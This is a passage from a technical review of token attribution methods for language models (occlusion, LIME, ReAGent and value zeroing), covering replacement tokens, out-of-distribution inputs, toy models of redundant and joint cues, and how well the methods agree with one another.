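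Keeping a fixed number of tokens also has drawbacks. In a 1,000-token prompt, keeping five tokens means replacing 995, and few scores are likely to pass. In a prompt of five tokens or fewer, there is nothing to replace, so any target in the model's top three should pass immediately. The test also changes as the model writes, because each generated token lengthens the context while the number of kept tokens stays at five. Users can switch to a proportion by setting the number of kept tokens to zero and supplying a ratio. A ratio of 0.3 corresponds to the 70% rule.

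Inseq has an option to reverse the stopping test so that it replaces the top-scoring tokens and keeps the rest. Unless the code also reverses the condition for stopping, the loop would end once the model could predict the target without the tokens scored as most important, which would be a sign that the scores are poor.

The 16 parallel probes may not correspond to the paper's three runs. Inseq's documentation doesn't describe how the software combines the probes, so the default settings may not reproduce the published procedure.

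### How much do the settings matter?

Zhao and Shan report that faithfulness isn't sensitive to the share of tokens replaced (10% to 30%), the rank the target must reach (three to five) or the number of tokens in the rationale (five to eight). They refer to these as four hyperparameters but name only three. Their supporting table covers the smallest GPT-2 model on prompts like the Tokyo one. It uses variants of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, expressed as the logarithm of the ratio to the result for random scores, so anything above zero is better than random:

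| Share replaced | Maximum rounds | Runs | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 5 | 1.910 | 1.623 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 3 | 2.089 | 3.009 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 5 | 1.752 | 2.170 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 3 | 1.752 | 2.170 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 5 | 2.090 | 4.009 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 3 | 2.406 | 1.481 |
| 30% | 5,000 | 3 | 2.039 | 1.639 |

Every setting beats random scores, but the settings differ widely. The highest comprehensiveness figure is 2.5 above the lowest. If these are natural logarithms, the best setting did over 12 times as well as the worst. The table also doesn't vary the rank or the size of the rationale, so it doesn't support the claim about those two settings.

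Two rows have the same settings (30%, 3,000 rounds and three runs) but different results. One has exactly the same results as a row with different settings, which suggests a copying error. If both results are genuine, the gap between 2.170 and 1.481 comes from randomness alone, and some of the other differences in the table may be noise too.

Zhao and Shan state that they used three runs throughout, but their main results for this model on these prompts, 2.09 and 4.009, match the row with five runs. That row also has the highest comprehensiveness in the table. This may be another labelling mistake, but the published score for this model could overstate how well the three-run version performs.

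The paper also gives inconsistent limits on the number of rounds. The caption of one appendix table gives a maximum of 3,000, but some averages in that table are above 4,000. A footnote gives 5,000, which must be closer to what the experiments used. Anyone trying to reproduce the results would have to guess the limit. Because the updates add up, the limit affects how sharp the scores are in any run that doesn't stop early.

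### What the target can be

In ReAGent's equations, each update uses only the probability of one target token, although the paper's abstract describes comparing the model's whole distribution over the vocabulary. Unlike occlusion, the published method therefore can't show which words favored "Tokyo" over "Paris". Inseq doesn't support custom targets for ReAGent either.

In principle, the same loop could use the difference between two probabilities, since that also lies between −1 and 1. The stopping test would need to change too, because "Tokyo" and "Paris" can both be among the top three predictions. A stricter test, such as requiring "Tokyo" to stay ahead of "Paris", would suit this comparison better.

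## Does it matter what takes the place of a removed token?

The replacement can affect a token's attribution score, because the score comes from comparing the original input with the altered one. ReAGent replaces removed tokens with real words, while occlusion and LIME usually insert a blank or delete the token.

### One word, six replacements

After the earlier prompt "She left Paris for Japan's capital," a model gives "Tokyo" a probability of 0.50. This example removes "Japan" from that prompt. The probabilities in this table are invented.

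| Replacement | What the model receives | Probability of "Tokyo" | Score of "Japan" | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | She left Paris for's capital, | 0.04 | 0.46 | What if the word were gone and the later words moved up? |
| Zero vector | Zeros instead of the word's embedding | 0.07 | 0.43 | What if this position held an empty vector? |
| Unknown-word or padding token | A special symbol | 0.02 | 0.48 | What if this position held a symbol for no particular word? |
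| Random word | She left Paris for spoon's capital, | 0.05 | 0.45 | What if an arbitrary word stood here? |
| A masked language model's prediction | She left Paris for Italy's capital, | 0.01 | 0.49 | What if a plausible alternative stood here? |
| Average over such predictions | Several versions, weighted by likelihood | 0.11 | 0.39 | How much does this word add to what its neighbours already suggest? |

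For the last row, suppose the masked language model gives "Italy" and "Spain" a probability of 0.30 each, and "England" and "Japan" 0.20 each. "Tokyo" has a probability of 0.50 after "Japan" and 0.01 after each of the others, so its weighted average is 0.11. The score is lower than in the other rows because a fifth of the weight goes to "Japan" itself.

Papers don't use these names consistently. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, compare their method with "zero" erasure, which replaces a token with the padding token (number zero in BERT's vocabulary) rather than a vector of zeros.

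### When a fall in probability only shows that the text is broken

The first four replacements tend to produce out-of-distribution text, so the target's probability may fall because the text is damaged rather than because the word is missing.

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a sentiment classifier that labels every ungrammatical sentence as negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece." as positive. Deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It's a.", which the classifier labels as negative, so the word gets a high score. But so does any other word whose removal breaks the grammar. In a negative review, such deletions don't change the label, and every word scores near zero.

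In an example from Kim and colleagues, a trained classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowers this to 0.890, but replacing it with "a" lowers it only to 0.977. Most of the first drop therefore seems to come from the padding token itself.

Broken text can also leave the probability high. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this with pre-BERT models in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly removed the least important word from an input as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. One question about a passage on Nikola Tesla was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model still gave the correct answer when only "did" was left of the question, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

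Questions of this kind could be cut to an average of 2.3 words without changing the model's answers. The cuts lowered people's F1 score on the questions from 81 to 32.

In another question, "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, nobody can tell which of the two teams the question is about, but the model's confidence hardly changed. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the scoring method, since the low score for "Broncos" correctly shows that the model neglects the word. They found a different problem when they recomputed the scores after each removal. In one question, removing a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

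**Why unfamiliar inputs are a problem for explanations.** Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data. But the model's response to a kind of input it never trained on depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights. They accept that, for a given trained model, the replacement caused the change in its output.

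Suppose we train two copies of a classifier, with different random seeds, to predict the sentiment of single words. Both give "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and neither saw the mask token during this training. If the first copy gives the mask token 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90, replacing "great" with the mask token produces a score of 0.45 for "great" in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

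Hase and colleagues also tested which replacements disturb BERT and RoBERTa classifiers least. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured the loss of accuracy. The mask token did well, as did keeping the text unchanged but blocking all attention to the removed positions. A zero vector was up to 10 points worse than the mask token, and averaging over a language model's predictions was often more than 10 points worse than the best option. Averaging may have done badly even if the filled-in text was natural, because a language model has to generate new content when most of a sentence is missing, and that content can point to a different label.

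To fix this, they included inputs with missing words in the training data. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and almost removed the differences between replacements. But the scores then explain the retrained model rather than the original, as with the fine-tuned GPT-2 of Vafa and colleagues.

**Text generators.** These findings are of limited use for choosing a blank today, because BERT and RoBERTa learned to handle mask tokens in pre-training and most text generators did not. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured the problem in Gemma-2b, a small generator from Google. They counted an input as out-of-distribution if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original sentences. The figures are for film reviews with 10% to 50% of the tokens replaced, and the ranges cover three ways of choosing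 those tokens:

| Replacement | Fine-tuned on the reviews | General instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0–2% | 20–81% |
| Unknown-word token | 1–2% | 97–100% |
| Mask token | 0–1% | 93–99% |
| Attention to the tokens blocked | 0% | 63–81% |
| Words from a trained editor model | 0–2% | 1–11% |

Most users want to explain a general-purpose model, so the second column is the relevant one for them. It suggests that the unknown-word token, Inseq's default for occlusion, is a poor choice for replacing many tokens at once. The low figures in the first column are harder to interpret because a fine-tuned model may have become worse at distinguishing odd text from ordinary text.

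Removing one token does much less damage than removing many. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found that deleting one word lowered the accuracy of BERT classifiers by 1 to 5 points on three datasets, while LIME's masks lowered it by 16 to 26 points. The objection therefore seems more serious for LIME than for occlusion. Next-token prediction may be more sensitive to a single deletion than classification is, though, especially if the missing word comes just before the target.

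### Drawing the replacement from a language model

Harbecke and Alt and Kim and colleagues proposed nearly the same repair in 2020. They let BERT suggest words for the gap and average the explained model's output over them. For a text generator, the score becomes

$$a_i=p(y_t\mid x)-\sum_{w}q(w\mid x_{\setminus i})\,p(y_t\mid x_{i\to w})$$

where *q* is the probability that the second model gives to word *w* after seeing the rest of the context. Harbecke and Alt draw 100 words at random from *q*. Kim and colleagues, who call the method input marginalization, use every word with a probability above 0.00001. They also compare log-odds, log<sub>2</sub>(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of probabilities.

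Harbecke and Alt illustrate their version with the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending." Deleting "forced" or replacing it with the unknown-word token hardly changes the classifier's prediction, because the rest of the review is still negative. BERT's suggested replacements include "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful", and any of these makes the classifier predict a positive review with near certainty, so "forced" gets a high score. This seems reasonable if the score is meant to measure what the word rules out, but the score then reflects the effect of positive words that were never in the review.

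On three classification tasks, scores from resampling correlated with scores from deletion at only 0.25 to 0.60. The correlation was lowest for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, presumably because deletion often breaks the grammar. The choice of replacement therefore matters, but these correlations don't show which replacement is better, and Harbecke and Alt don't consider their experiments exhaustive.

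Kim and colleagues claimed an improvement. Words people had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with their method and 0.175 with the padding token. They also replaced the highest-scoring words in 700 film reviews one by one and tracked the classifier's probability for its original label. The probability fell faster with their scores, giving an area under the curve of 0.497 compared with 0.528.

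However, this second test replaces the removed words with BERT's suggestions, as input marginalization does. When Pham and colleagues repeated the test, input marginalization again did best, with an area of 0.492 against 0.507 for scores from plain deletion (lower is better). When they deleted the words in the test instead, scores from deletion did better, with 0.424 against 0.473 for input marginalization.

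They then used tests that avoid this bias. In one, they removed each method's highest-scoring words from all the reviews and retrained the classifier, expecting accuracy to fall more if the words had mattered more. Input marginalization was never significantly better than deletion, and in one of six comparisons it was significantly worse. It also agreed less with the words people had highlighted.

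The results were better for LIME. When Pham and colleagues filled the many gaps it leaves in a text with BERT's top suggestions, LIME did slightly but consistently better in retraining tests, though it agreed no more closely with people's highlights. This fits their finding that broken text is a bigger problem when many words are missing.

### Words that their neighbours predict

A language model that fills a gap well will often put the original word back. Splitting the sum in the formula into the original word and all the others gives

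$$a_i=(1-q_i)\,(p-\bar p)$$

where *q<sub>i</sub>* is the second model's probability for the original word, *p* is the target's original probability and *p̄* is its average probability with the other words. The first factor has nothing to do with the model we want to explain. If it is close to zero, so is the score.

Take the prompt "She lives in San Francisco, in the state of", which a model continues with "California" at a probability of 0.90. With invented figures, the scores might be:

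| What we replace | Second model's probability for the original | Average probability of "California" with other words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| San | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Francisco | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| San Francisco | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

"San" scores 0.01 even though any other word in its place would cut the probability of "California" by more than half. Its score could reach at most 0.018, and only if every other word reduced that probability to zero. "Francisco" scores higher, but its likely alternatives include "Diego", which also makes "California" likely. Only replacing the whole name shows how much the prediction depends on it.

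Pham and colleagues give the example of "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff." BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997 and "air" with 0.988, so both words score near zero. They still scored near zero after the researchers randomised the classifier's final layer three times, even though this should have changed which words mattered.

Such words are common. In the three datasets, BERT's top suggestion was the original word 49%, 60% and 65% of the time, with an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. When BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.81, that word's score in the formula above can't exceed 19% of the target's original probability.

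The low scores are a fair answer to the question in the last row of the first table, because "San" adds little information once the reader has seen "Francisco". But they don't show whether the model uses "San", since a model can rely heavily on a word even if it could have made the same prediction without it.

Leaving the original word out of the average does not solve the problem. The score for "San" would rise to 0.50, but would come entirely from phrases like "South Francisco", which are as unnatural as the text the method was supposed to avoid. Replacing whole phrases works better. Kim and colleagues give a formula for replacing several tokens jointly, and Pham and colleagues also suggest working with phrases.

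ReAGent has the same weakness in a milder form, because it replaces several tokens in each round. If the software hides all of them before RoBERTa fills the gaps, "Francisco" is also missing in about 22% of the rounds that replace "San" in a ten-token context. RoBERTa is then more likely to fill in a different city. When "Francisco" stays visible, RoBERTa will nearly always restore "San", and those rounds provide no evidence about whether the model depends on it.

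### The scores depend on a second model

Kim and colleagues also showed that the scores can depend heavily on the choice of the second model. They fine-tuned BERT's word predictions on film reviews for two epochs and recomputed the scores for the same classifier. In one example, the score of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They consider the new scores more reasonable, since neither word expresses an opinion. But the classifier had not changed, so at least one set of scores misrepresents how much it relied on these words.

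The formula may explain this. After fine-tuning on film reviews, BERT can give the word "film" a high probability regardless of how the classifier uses it. Suppose replacing "film" with other words lowers the classifier's probability by 0.40 on average. If BERT gives "film" a probability of 0.40 before fine-tuning and 0.98 afterwards, the word's score falls from 0.24 to 0.008.

Harbecke and Alt add that even good language models sometimes suggest ungrammatical words, or grammatical ones that make no sense for the task. With a text generator, the second model should receive only the context. If it also receives the generated answer, it will use "Tokyo" to put "Japan" back into the prompt.

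Resampling also takes far more computation. Kim and colleagues needed an average of 791 replacement words per token. A 36-token prompt would therefore require about 28,500 runs of the model being explained for each generated token, compared with 36 for deletion. Pham and colleagues reached the same conclusions with only the ten most likely words, which would take 360 runs for the same prompt.

Zhao and Shan chose RoBERTa for ReAGent after two other sources of replacement words did poorly in their own tests.

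### Fluent replacements for LIME

*LIME-LLM*, from January 2026, uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model, to write the replacements. For each mask, the model keeps the unmasked words unchanged and fills the gaps with fluent text. It is told either to preserve the classifier's original label (a neutral infill) or to push the text toward a different label (a boundary infill). The method generates ten texts of each kind, runs the classifier on all 20 and fits a weighted linear surrogate, as LIME does.

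The study explained BERT classifiers on 50 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), HateXplain (hateful or offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). It compared the scores with words that people had highlighted. The baselines were LIME, a version of Shapley values, a gradient method called integrated gradients, and LLiMe, which has a language model paraphrase the text freely. The figures are AUROC, where a random ranking scores 0.50:

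| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Shapley values | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM had the best result on every dataset, though its lead over integrated gradients on SST-2 was small. On a second measure, which emphasises precision, integrated gradients did slightly better on SST-2 and HateXplain.

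The comparison with LIME is hard to trust. A method with no useful signal would score about 0.50, so the paper's argument that broken text gives LIME no useful signal doesn't explain its score of 0.255 on CoLA. Reversing LIME's ranking there would produce 0.745, well above LIME-LLM. This is only a guess, but the LIME baseline may have explained the same class for every text instead of the predicted one. That would reverse its ranking on CoLA, where every test sentence is ungrammatical, and produce about 0.50 on SST-2, where half the reviews are positive.

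The second model also strongly influences the results. For boundary infills, the method deliberately masks words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, so some of the agreement with people may come from the choice of masks. With GPT-4.1 instead of Claude, the result on SST-2 falls from 0.681 to 0.578. Twenty samples are also too few to determine the 21 coefficients for a 20-word sentence, counting the intercept, so the fitted values depend partly on the penalty.

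The study did not test text generation, so it is unclear whether its findings carry over. Both instructions refer to a label, which a generator does not have. One could ask for infills that keep "Tokyo" likely and others that make "Paris" likely, but each generated token would need its own set. A 50-token answer would take 1,000 rewritten prompts. Like the tests of RoPE-LIME, the study measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Plausibility would also be harder to measure for a generator, because people would have to mark the important words separately for each generated token.

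### Where value zeroing stands

Value zeroing leaves the prompt intact, but it still replaces a token's value vector with zeros. Without that token's contribution, the rest of the layer may receive a state that never occurs in normal use. This disturbance doesn't build up from layer to layer, because each layer starts from the original run's vectors.

Zero is also not always a neutral value. Suppose a position gives half of its attention to "the", whose value vector is (3, 0), and half to "Japan", whose value vector is (3, 1), and adds the result to its own vector, (0, 2). If we again leave out the normalisation and feed-forward steps, the output is (3, 2.5). Zeroing "the" moves the output by a cosine distance of 0.056, and zeroing "Japan" moves it by 0.027, so "the" ranks first. But zeroing "the" mostly removes the 3 that both vectors share, which doesn't distinguish the two words. If we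 replace each value vector with the average of the two instead of zeros, the distances shrink to 0.0011 for "the" and 0.0013 for "Japan", so "Japan" ranks first.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results are a further reason for caution. Blocking attention leaves the text unchanged, as value zeroing does, but it still made most inputs out-of-distribution for the instruction-tuned model. However, their intervention was much stronger than value zeroing, because it removed up to half of the tokens at once and let the attention weights shift.

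The value patching test of Amirzadeh and colleagues comes closer to a plausible replacement, because its value vectors come from real text. Its results broadly agree with those of value zeroing, which suggests that the zeros did not cause the main pattern in that study. There is no general way to check this, because, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* acknowledges, no gold standard exists for what happens inside a model.

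## Why can the four methods rank the same tokens differently?

The four methods could disagree even with a perfect replacement, one that removed a token's information and disturbed nothing else. Each method measures a token's effect under different conditions, and the effect can depend on which other tokens are present. Two artificial models show this more clearly than a real one, because we know exactly how they work.

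### Two cues, two rules

Two hypothetical models read the same context of ten tokens, and in both, only two tokens, the cues A and B, affect the probability of the target token. The redundant model gives the target a probability of 0.9 if at least one cue is present and 0.1 if neither is. The joint model gives it 0.9 only if both cues are present, and 0.1 otherwise. "Japan" and "yen" might be redundant cues for "Tokyo", while "Japan" and "capital" are closer to joint cues. Both models give the target 0.9 after the full context, so we can't tell them apart until we remove one of the cues.

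**Occlusion** removes A and leaves B in place. The redundant model still gives the target 0.9, so A scores 0. In the joint model, the target drops from 0.9 to 0.1, so A scores 0.8. B gets the same scores as A.

**LIME** removes tokens at random. Suppose it keeps each token with probability *q*, weights all the masked texts equally and uses enough of them for random error to vanish. A's score is then the average output with A minus the average output without it. In the redundant model, the output with A is always 0.9, while the output without A depends on whether B is there:

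$$0.9-\bigl[0.9\,q+0.1\,(1-q)\bigr]=0.8\,(1-q)$$

The same calculation for the joint model gives 0.8*q*. With *q* = 0.7, A scores 0.24 in the redundant model and 0.56 in the joint one. With *q* = 0.5, it scores 0.40 in both, so the scores can't be used to tell the two models apart. If LIME keeps fewer than half the tokens, A scores higher in the redundant model. As *q* approaches 1, the scores approach those from occlusion.

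**ReAGent** replaces three of the ten tokens in each round, which it can do in 120 ways. Suppose the replacements never contain a cue. In the redundant model, the probability falls only if ReAGent replaces both cues, which happens in 8 of the 120 sets. The update in each of these rounds is logit(0.9), or 2.20, so A gains an average of 8 × 2.20 / 120 = 0.146 per round. A neutral token is replaced in one of those eight sets and kept in the other seven, so it loses an average of 0.110 per round.

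In the joint model, the probability falls in the 64 sets that contain at least one cue. A is replaced in 36 of these sets and kept in 28, and this difference of 8 again gives an average gain of 0.146. But a neutral token is replaced in only 15 of them and kept in 49, so it loses 0.622.

The final softmax depends only on the gaps between running scores, and the gap between A and a neutral token grows three times as fast in the joint model as in the redundant one. After ten rounds at these average rates, A's final score would be about 13 times that of a neutral token in the redundant model and about 2,200 times in the joint model.

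**Value zeroing** requires assumptions about the model's internals. Suppose the last position's own vector is (1, 0), A and B each have a value vector of (0, 1) and an attention weight of 0.4, and the other tokens have value vectors of zero. If we ignore the normalisation and feed-forward steps, the layer's output is (1, 0.8). Zeroing A's value vector changes the output to (1, 0.4), which is a cosine distance of 0.043 from the original.

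The value zeroing score is the same for both models if they differ only in a later layer. For example, the redundant model might predict the target whenever the second number is above 0.2, and the joint model only when it is above 0.7. Value zeroing compares the vectors before either model applies its rule. If the rule were part of the same layer's feed-forward step, the scores could differ.

| Method | Redundant cues | Joint cues |
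|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: score of A | 0 | 0.80 |
| LIME, keeping each token with probability 0.7: score of A | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| LIME, keeping each token with probability 0.5: score of A | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| ReAGent: average update per round for A | +0.146 | +0.146 |
| ReAGent: average update per round for a neutral token | −0.110 | −0.622 |
| Value zeroing: score of A | 0.043 | 0.043 |

With occlusion, LIME and value zeroing, neutral tokens score zero in both models.

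These differences can change the ranking. Suppose one of the neutral tokens, C, raises the target's probability by 0.05 whenever it is present. In the redundant model, occlusion gives C a score of 0.05 and both cues, A and B, a score of 0, so C ranks first. LIME also gives C 0.05, but it gives A and B 0.24 or 0.40, so they rank above C. ReAGent's average updates also put A and B above C. C's rank under value zeroing depends on its value vector and attention weight, which can't be inferred from its effect on the probability.

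### When either cue passes the stopping test

The figures for ReAGent are averages over many rounds, and a real run may stop before it reaches them. Suppose the target is among the model's top three predictions when its probability is 0.9 but not when it is 0.1, and the stopping test keeps the three highest-scoring tokens. As in the earlier table for ten tokens, the random starting scores then pass the test 53% of the time in the redundant model and 7% in the joint one. With Inseq's default of keeping five tokens, they pass 78% and 22% of the time.

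Most of these lucky starts put only one of the two redundant cues in the top three. Of the 64 sets of three tokens that contain at least one cue, only eight contain both. About 47% of all runs on the redundant model therefore stop immediately with one cue in the top three and the other ranked lower.

If the starting scores fail the test, the loop needs a round that replaces both cues. The scores don't change until such a round occurs, and there is an even chance that none of the first ten rounds does this. That round raises A and B by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at its random starting value throughout the run, and which of the two ranks higher is random. Averaging over three runs shrinks the gap, but the order is still random.

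ReAGent can give two joint cues very different scores in a single run, even when they matter equally. This is because it replaces exactly one of them in 47% of rounds, which changes the gap between their running scores by 4.39 in one direction or the other.

### Supplying content or directing attention

In the toy models, A and B contribute information, but some tokens instead help the model find information. For example, a model continues the prompt "Ann lives in Rome. Bob lives in Oslo. Bob works in" with "Oslo". The word "Oslo" in the prompt supplies the answer, while the second "Bob" determines which city is relevant.

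Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.05 when "Oslo" is blanked and to 0.45 when the second "Bob" is blanked. Occlusion scores them 0.85 and 0.45, so both look important. In the layer where the last position reads the name of the city, value zeroing may give "Bob" a score close to zero, because "Bob" by then mainly affects the attention weights, which the method holds fixed. "Bob" may score highly in an earlier layer, where its value vector passed the name on to the last position. Its final rank depends on how the user combines the layers.

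The token that marks the start of the text is a more common example. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) scored the inputs of a text generator with integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The chat template's tokens received 36% of the total, much of it on the start token, which attracts attention without carrying content. Value zeroing would probably rank this token low, and occlusion with Inseq's defaults can give it a score of exactly zero in GPT-2.

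### Signs, totals and targets

Some disagreement comes from the form of the scores rather than from what the methods measure:

| Method | Score of a token that makes the target less likely | Fixed total | Depends on the target token | Varies between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Negative in Captum, positive in Inseq | No | Yes | No |
| LIME | Negative | No | Yes | Yes |
| Value zeroing | Positive | No | No | No |
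| ReAGent | Close to zero | Yes, one | Yes | Yes |

Whether two methods agree can depend on whether their scores keep their signs. In the earlier example with "Paris", "Japan" and "capital", occlusion and equal-weight LIME both rank "Japan" first, "capital" second and "Paris" last when the scores are signed. Their Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical, is therefore 1. With absolute values, occlusion ranks "Paris" second but LIME still ranks it last, and the correlation falls to 0.50.

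Other measures of agreement give different figures for the same two rankings. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines six, based on interviews with 25 data scientists about what they count as disagreement. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* tokens that the two methods have in common. For the top two of the unsigned rankings above, this is one half, since only "Japan" appears in both. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of token pairs that both methods put in the same order, which is two thirds here. The other measures are Spearman correlation and three stricter versions of feature agreement, which require the shared tokens to have the same rank, the same sign or both.

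**Totals.** In the same interviews, 24 of the 25 participants said that raw scores from different methods are not directly comparable. Dividing each method's scores by their total puts them on one scale but removes information about how large they were. If occlusion gives two tokens scores of 0.003 and 0.001 and the rest zero, the normalised scores are 75% and 25%, the same as for scores of 0.60 and 0.20. When two cues are redundant, the original scores may all be this small, so the normalised ones would mostly show noise.

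Normalising non-negative scores doesn't change their order for a single target token, so it can't explain a difference in rank, but it can affect whether a reader sees a token as important. Huang and Chan note that attribution methods for large language models also differ in the density of their scores, which can affect tests of faithfulness. After a long run, ReAGent may give nearly all of the score to one token, while value zeroing may give many tokens moderate scores, even if they rank the tokens the same way.

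Value zeroing scores don't depend on which token the software picks next, but occlusion scores do. If the software picked "Paris" instead of "Tokyo" in the earlier example, the occlusion score of "Japan" would become negative. Comparing the two methods can therefore give different results for the same prompt and model if the software picks a different token.

The way of measuring the target's likelihood matters too. Nguyen tested this on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open text generator, using 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and answers of up to 16 tokens. The attribution method was always integrated gradients, and only one setting changed at a time:

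| Comparison | Spearman correlation | Share of top five tokens in common |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Scoring the generated words too, or only the prompt | 0.63 | 0.56 |

All four rows compare the rankings of the prompt tokens. Signed occlusion scores for a single token rank the inputs identically on probability and log-probability, but integrated gradients can rank them differently, as the third row shows, because it adds up many small changes along a path. At each point on the path, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability. The probability changes along the path, so the two totals weight parts of the path differently.

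LIME should have a similar problem, because it averages over masked texts whose probabilities vary widely. The exact figures apply only to integrated gradients, but they are a reason to check the settings before attributing a difference in rankings to the methods.

Some users have no access to the model's probabilities. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applies occlusion and LIME to a model that writes its prediction as a decimal number between 0 and 1. If the model writes 0.9 for the original sentence and for most sentences with one word missing, most of the occlusion scores are zero and occlusion cannot rank those words. LIME removes several words at a time and may still find differences between them.

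### Differences caused by chance

LIME and ReAGent can also rank the same tokens differently from one run to the next, because both sample at random. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) replaces masked tokens with the padding token's embedding in both occlusion and LIME, which removes one source of disagreement between them. But it runs LIME on only 50 masked versions of each input, the default in Captum, so LIME's ranking may still vary between runs.

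In the toy models with *q* = 0.5, the linear surrogate misses every output by 0.2 because it can't represent how the cues interact. The standard error of each score is therefore 0.4/√*N* for *N* masked texts, or about 0.057 with 50 texts. A and B both have a true score of 0.40, but the difference between their estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.08. LIME would usually rank both above the neutral tokens, but the order of A and B would be random. With 5,000 masked texts, the standard deviation would fall to 0.008, but the two scores still wouldn't be equal, so one cue would always rank above the other.

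Random error also lowers the correlation between methods. Suppose two LIME runs on the same prompt correlate at 0.64. Even if LIME's scores without random error matched the occlusion scores perfectly, a single run would correlate with the occlusion scores at only about 0.8, the square root of 0.64. A study that compares methods should therefore report the correlation between repeated runs of each method.

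### How closely value zeroing matches blank-out scores in BERT

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* includes a direct comparison between value zeroing and a form of occlusion. It uses the BLiMP sentences in which one cue determines the correct form of a masked word. For each input token, the blank-out score is the fall in the probability of the correct form after blanking that token, with an unknown-word token in its place in the paper's example. The probability is a softmax over only two candidates, such as "were" and "was". Since value zeroing produces separate scores for each layer, Mohebbi and colleagues combined them with rollout and then computed the Spearman correlation with the blank-out scores. Some of the results were:

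| Score | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Attention weighted by value-vector length | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| ALTI, an earlier context-mixing score | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Raw attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Random scores | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Value zeroing had the highest correlation of the methods tested. Mohebbi and colleagues conclude that it is more faithful than the others, but correlations of 0.26 and 0.31 still indicate low agreement between two methods' rankings.

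The low figures may exaggerate the disagreement about the words that matter. In a short sentence with one cue, blanking most of the other tokens probably changes very little, so their order in the blank-out ranking may be close to random. If two methods agree on the top token out of *n* and their rankings of the rest are unrelated, the average Spearman correlation is 3/(*n* + 1), which is 0.27 for ten tokens. The BERT results are about what we would see if the methods always agreed on the cue in sentences of this length and on nothing else, but they would also fit weak agreement throughout the ranking. Reporting how often both methods put the cue first would distinguish these explanations.

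The paper gives one example that fits the first explanation. The model has to choose between "were" and "was" in "The pictures of some hat [blank] scaring Marcus". Both methods give "pictures" a high score, and blanking that word lowers the probability of "were" by 0.99. The gradient-based methods tend to highlight "hat", a singular noun that could mislead the model.

Mohebbi and colleagues designed value zeroing to avoid the changes in attention that blanking out a token causes, but they then used blank-out scores as the standard of faithfulness. If those changes matter, value zeroing and blank-out scores should disagree somewhat even when both methods work as intended. Rollout's assumption of fixed proportions may lower the correlation further.

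### Evidence from text generators

There seem to be no published rank correlations between the four methods on decoder-only models, the left-to-right design that most text generators use. For LIME and ReAGent, the closest evidence is a handful of examples in the ReAGent paper. In one, GPT-2 continues "Super Mario Land is a side scrolling platform video game developed by" with "Nintendo". Zhao and Shan point out that ReAGent emphasises "Super Mario" more than LIME does. This shows that the two methods can differ on a generator, but not how often.

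In Nguyen's results, one method's scores on one generator before and after a single change of settings correlated at only 0.47 to 0.63. A correlation of 0.5 between two methods such as LIME and occlusion would therefore be hard to interpret unless both explained the same quantity and scored the same set of tokens.

*Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) compared several attribution methods for text summarisation on XSum, a set of news articles with short summaries. Attention weights and DeepLIFT agreed most closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.64 and a rank agreement of 0.75. LIME consistently agreed less with the other methods, and its rank agreement with attention was 0.54.

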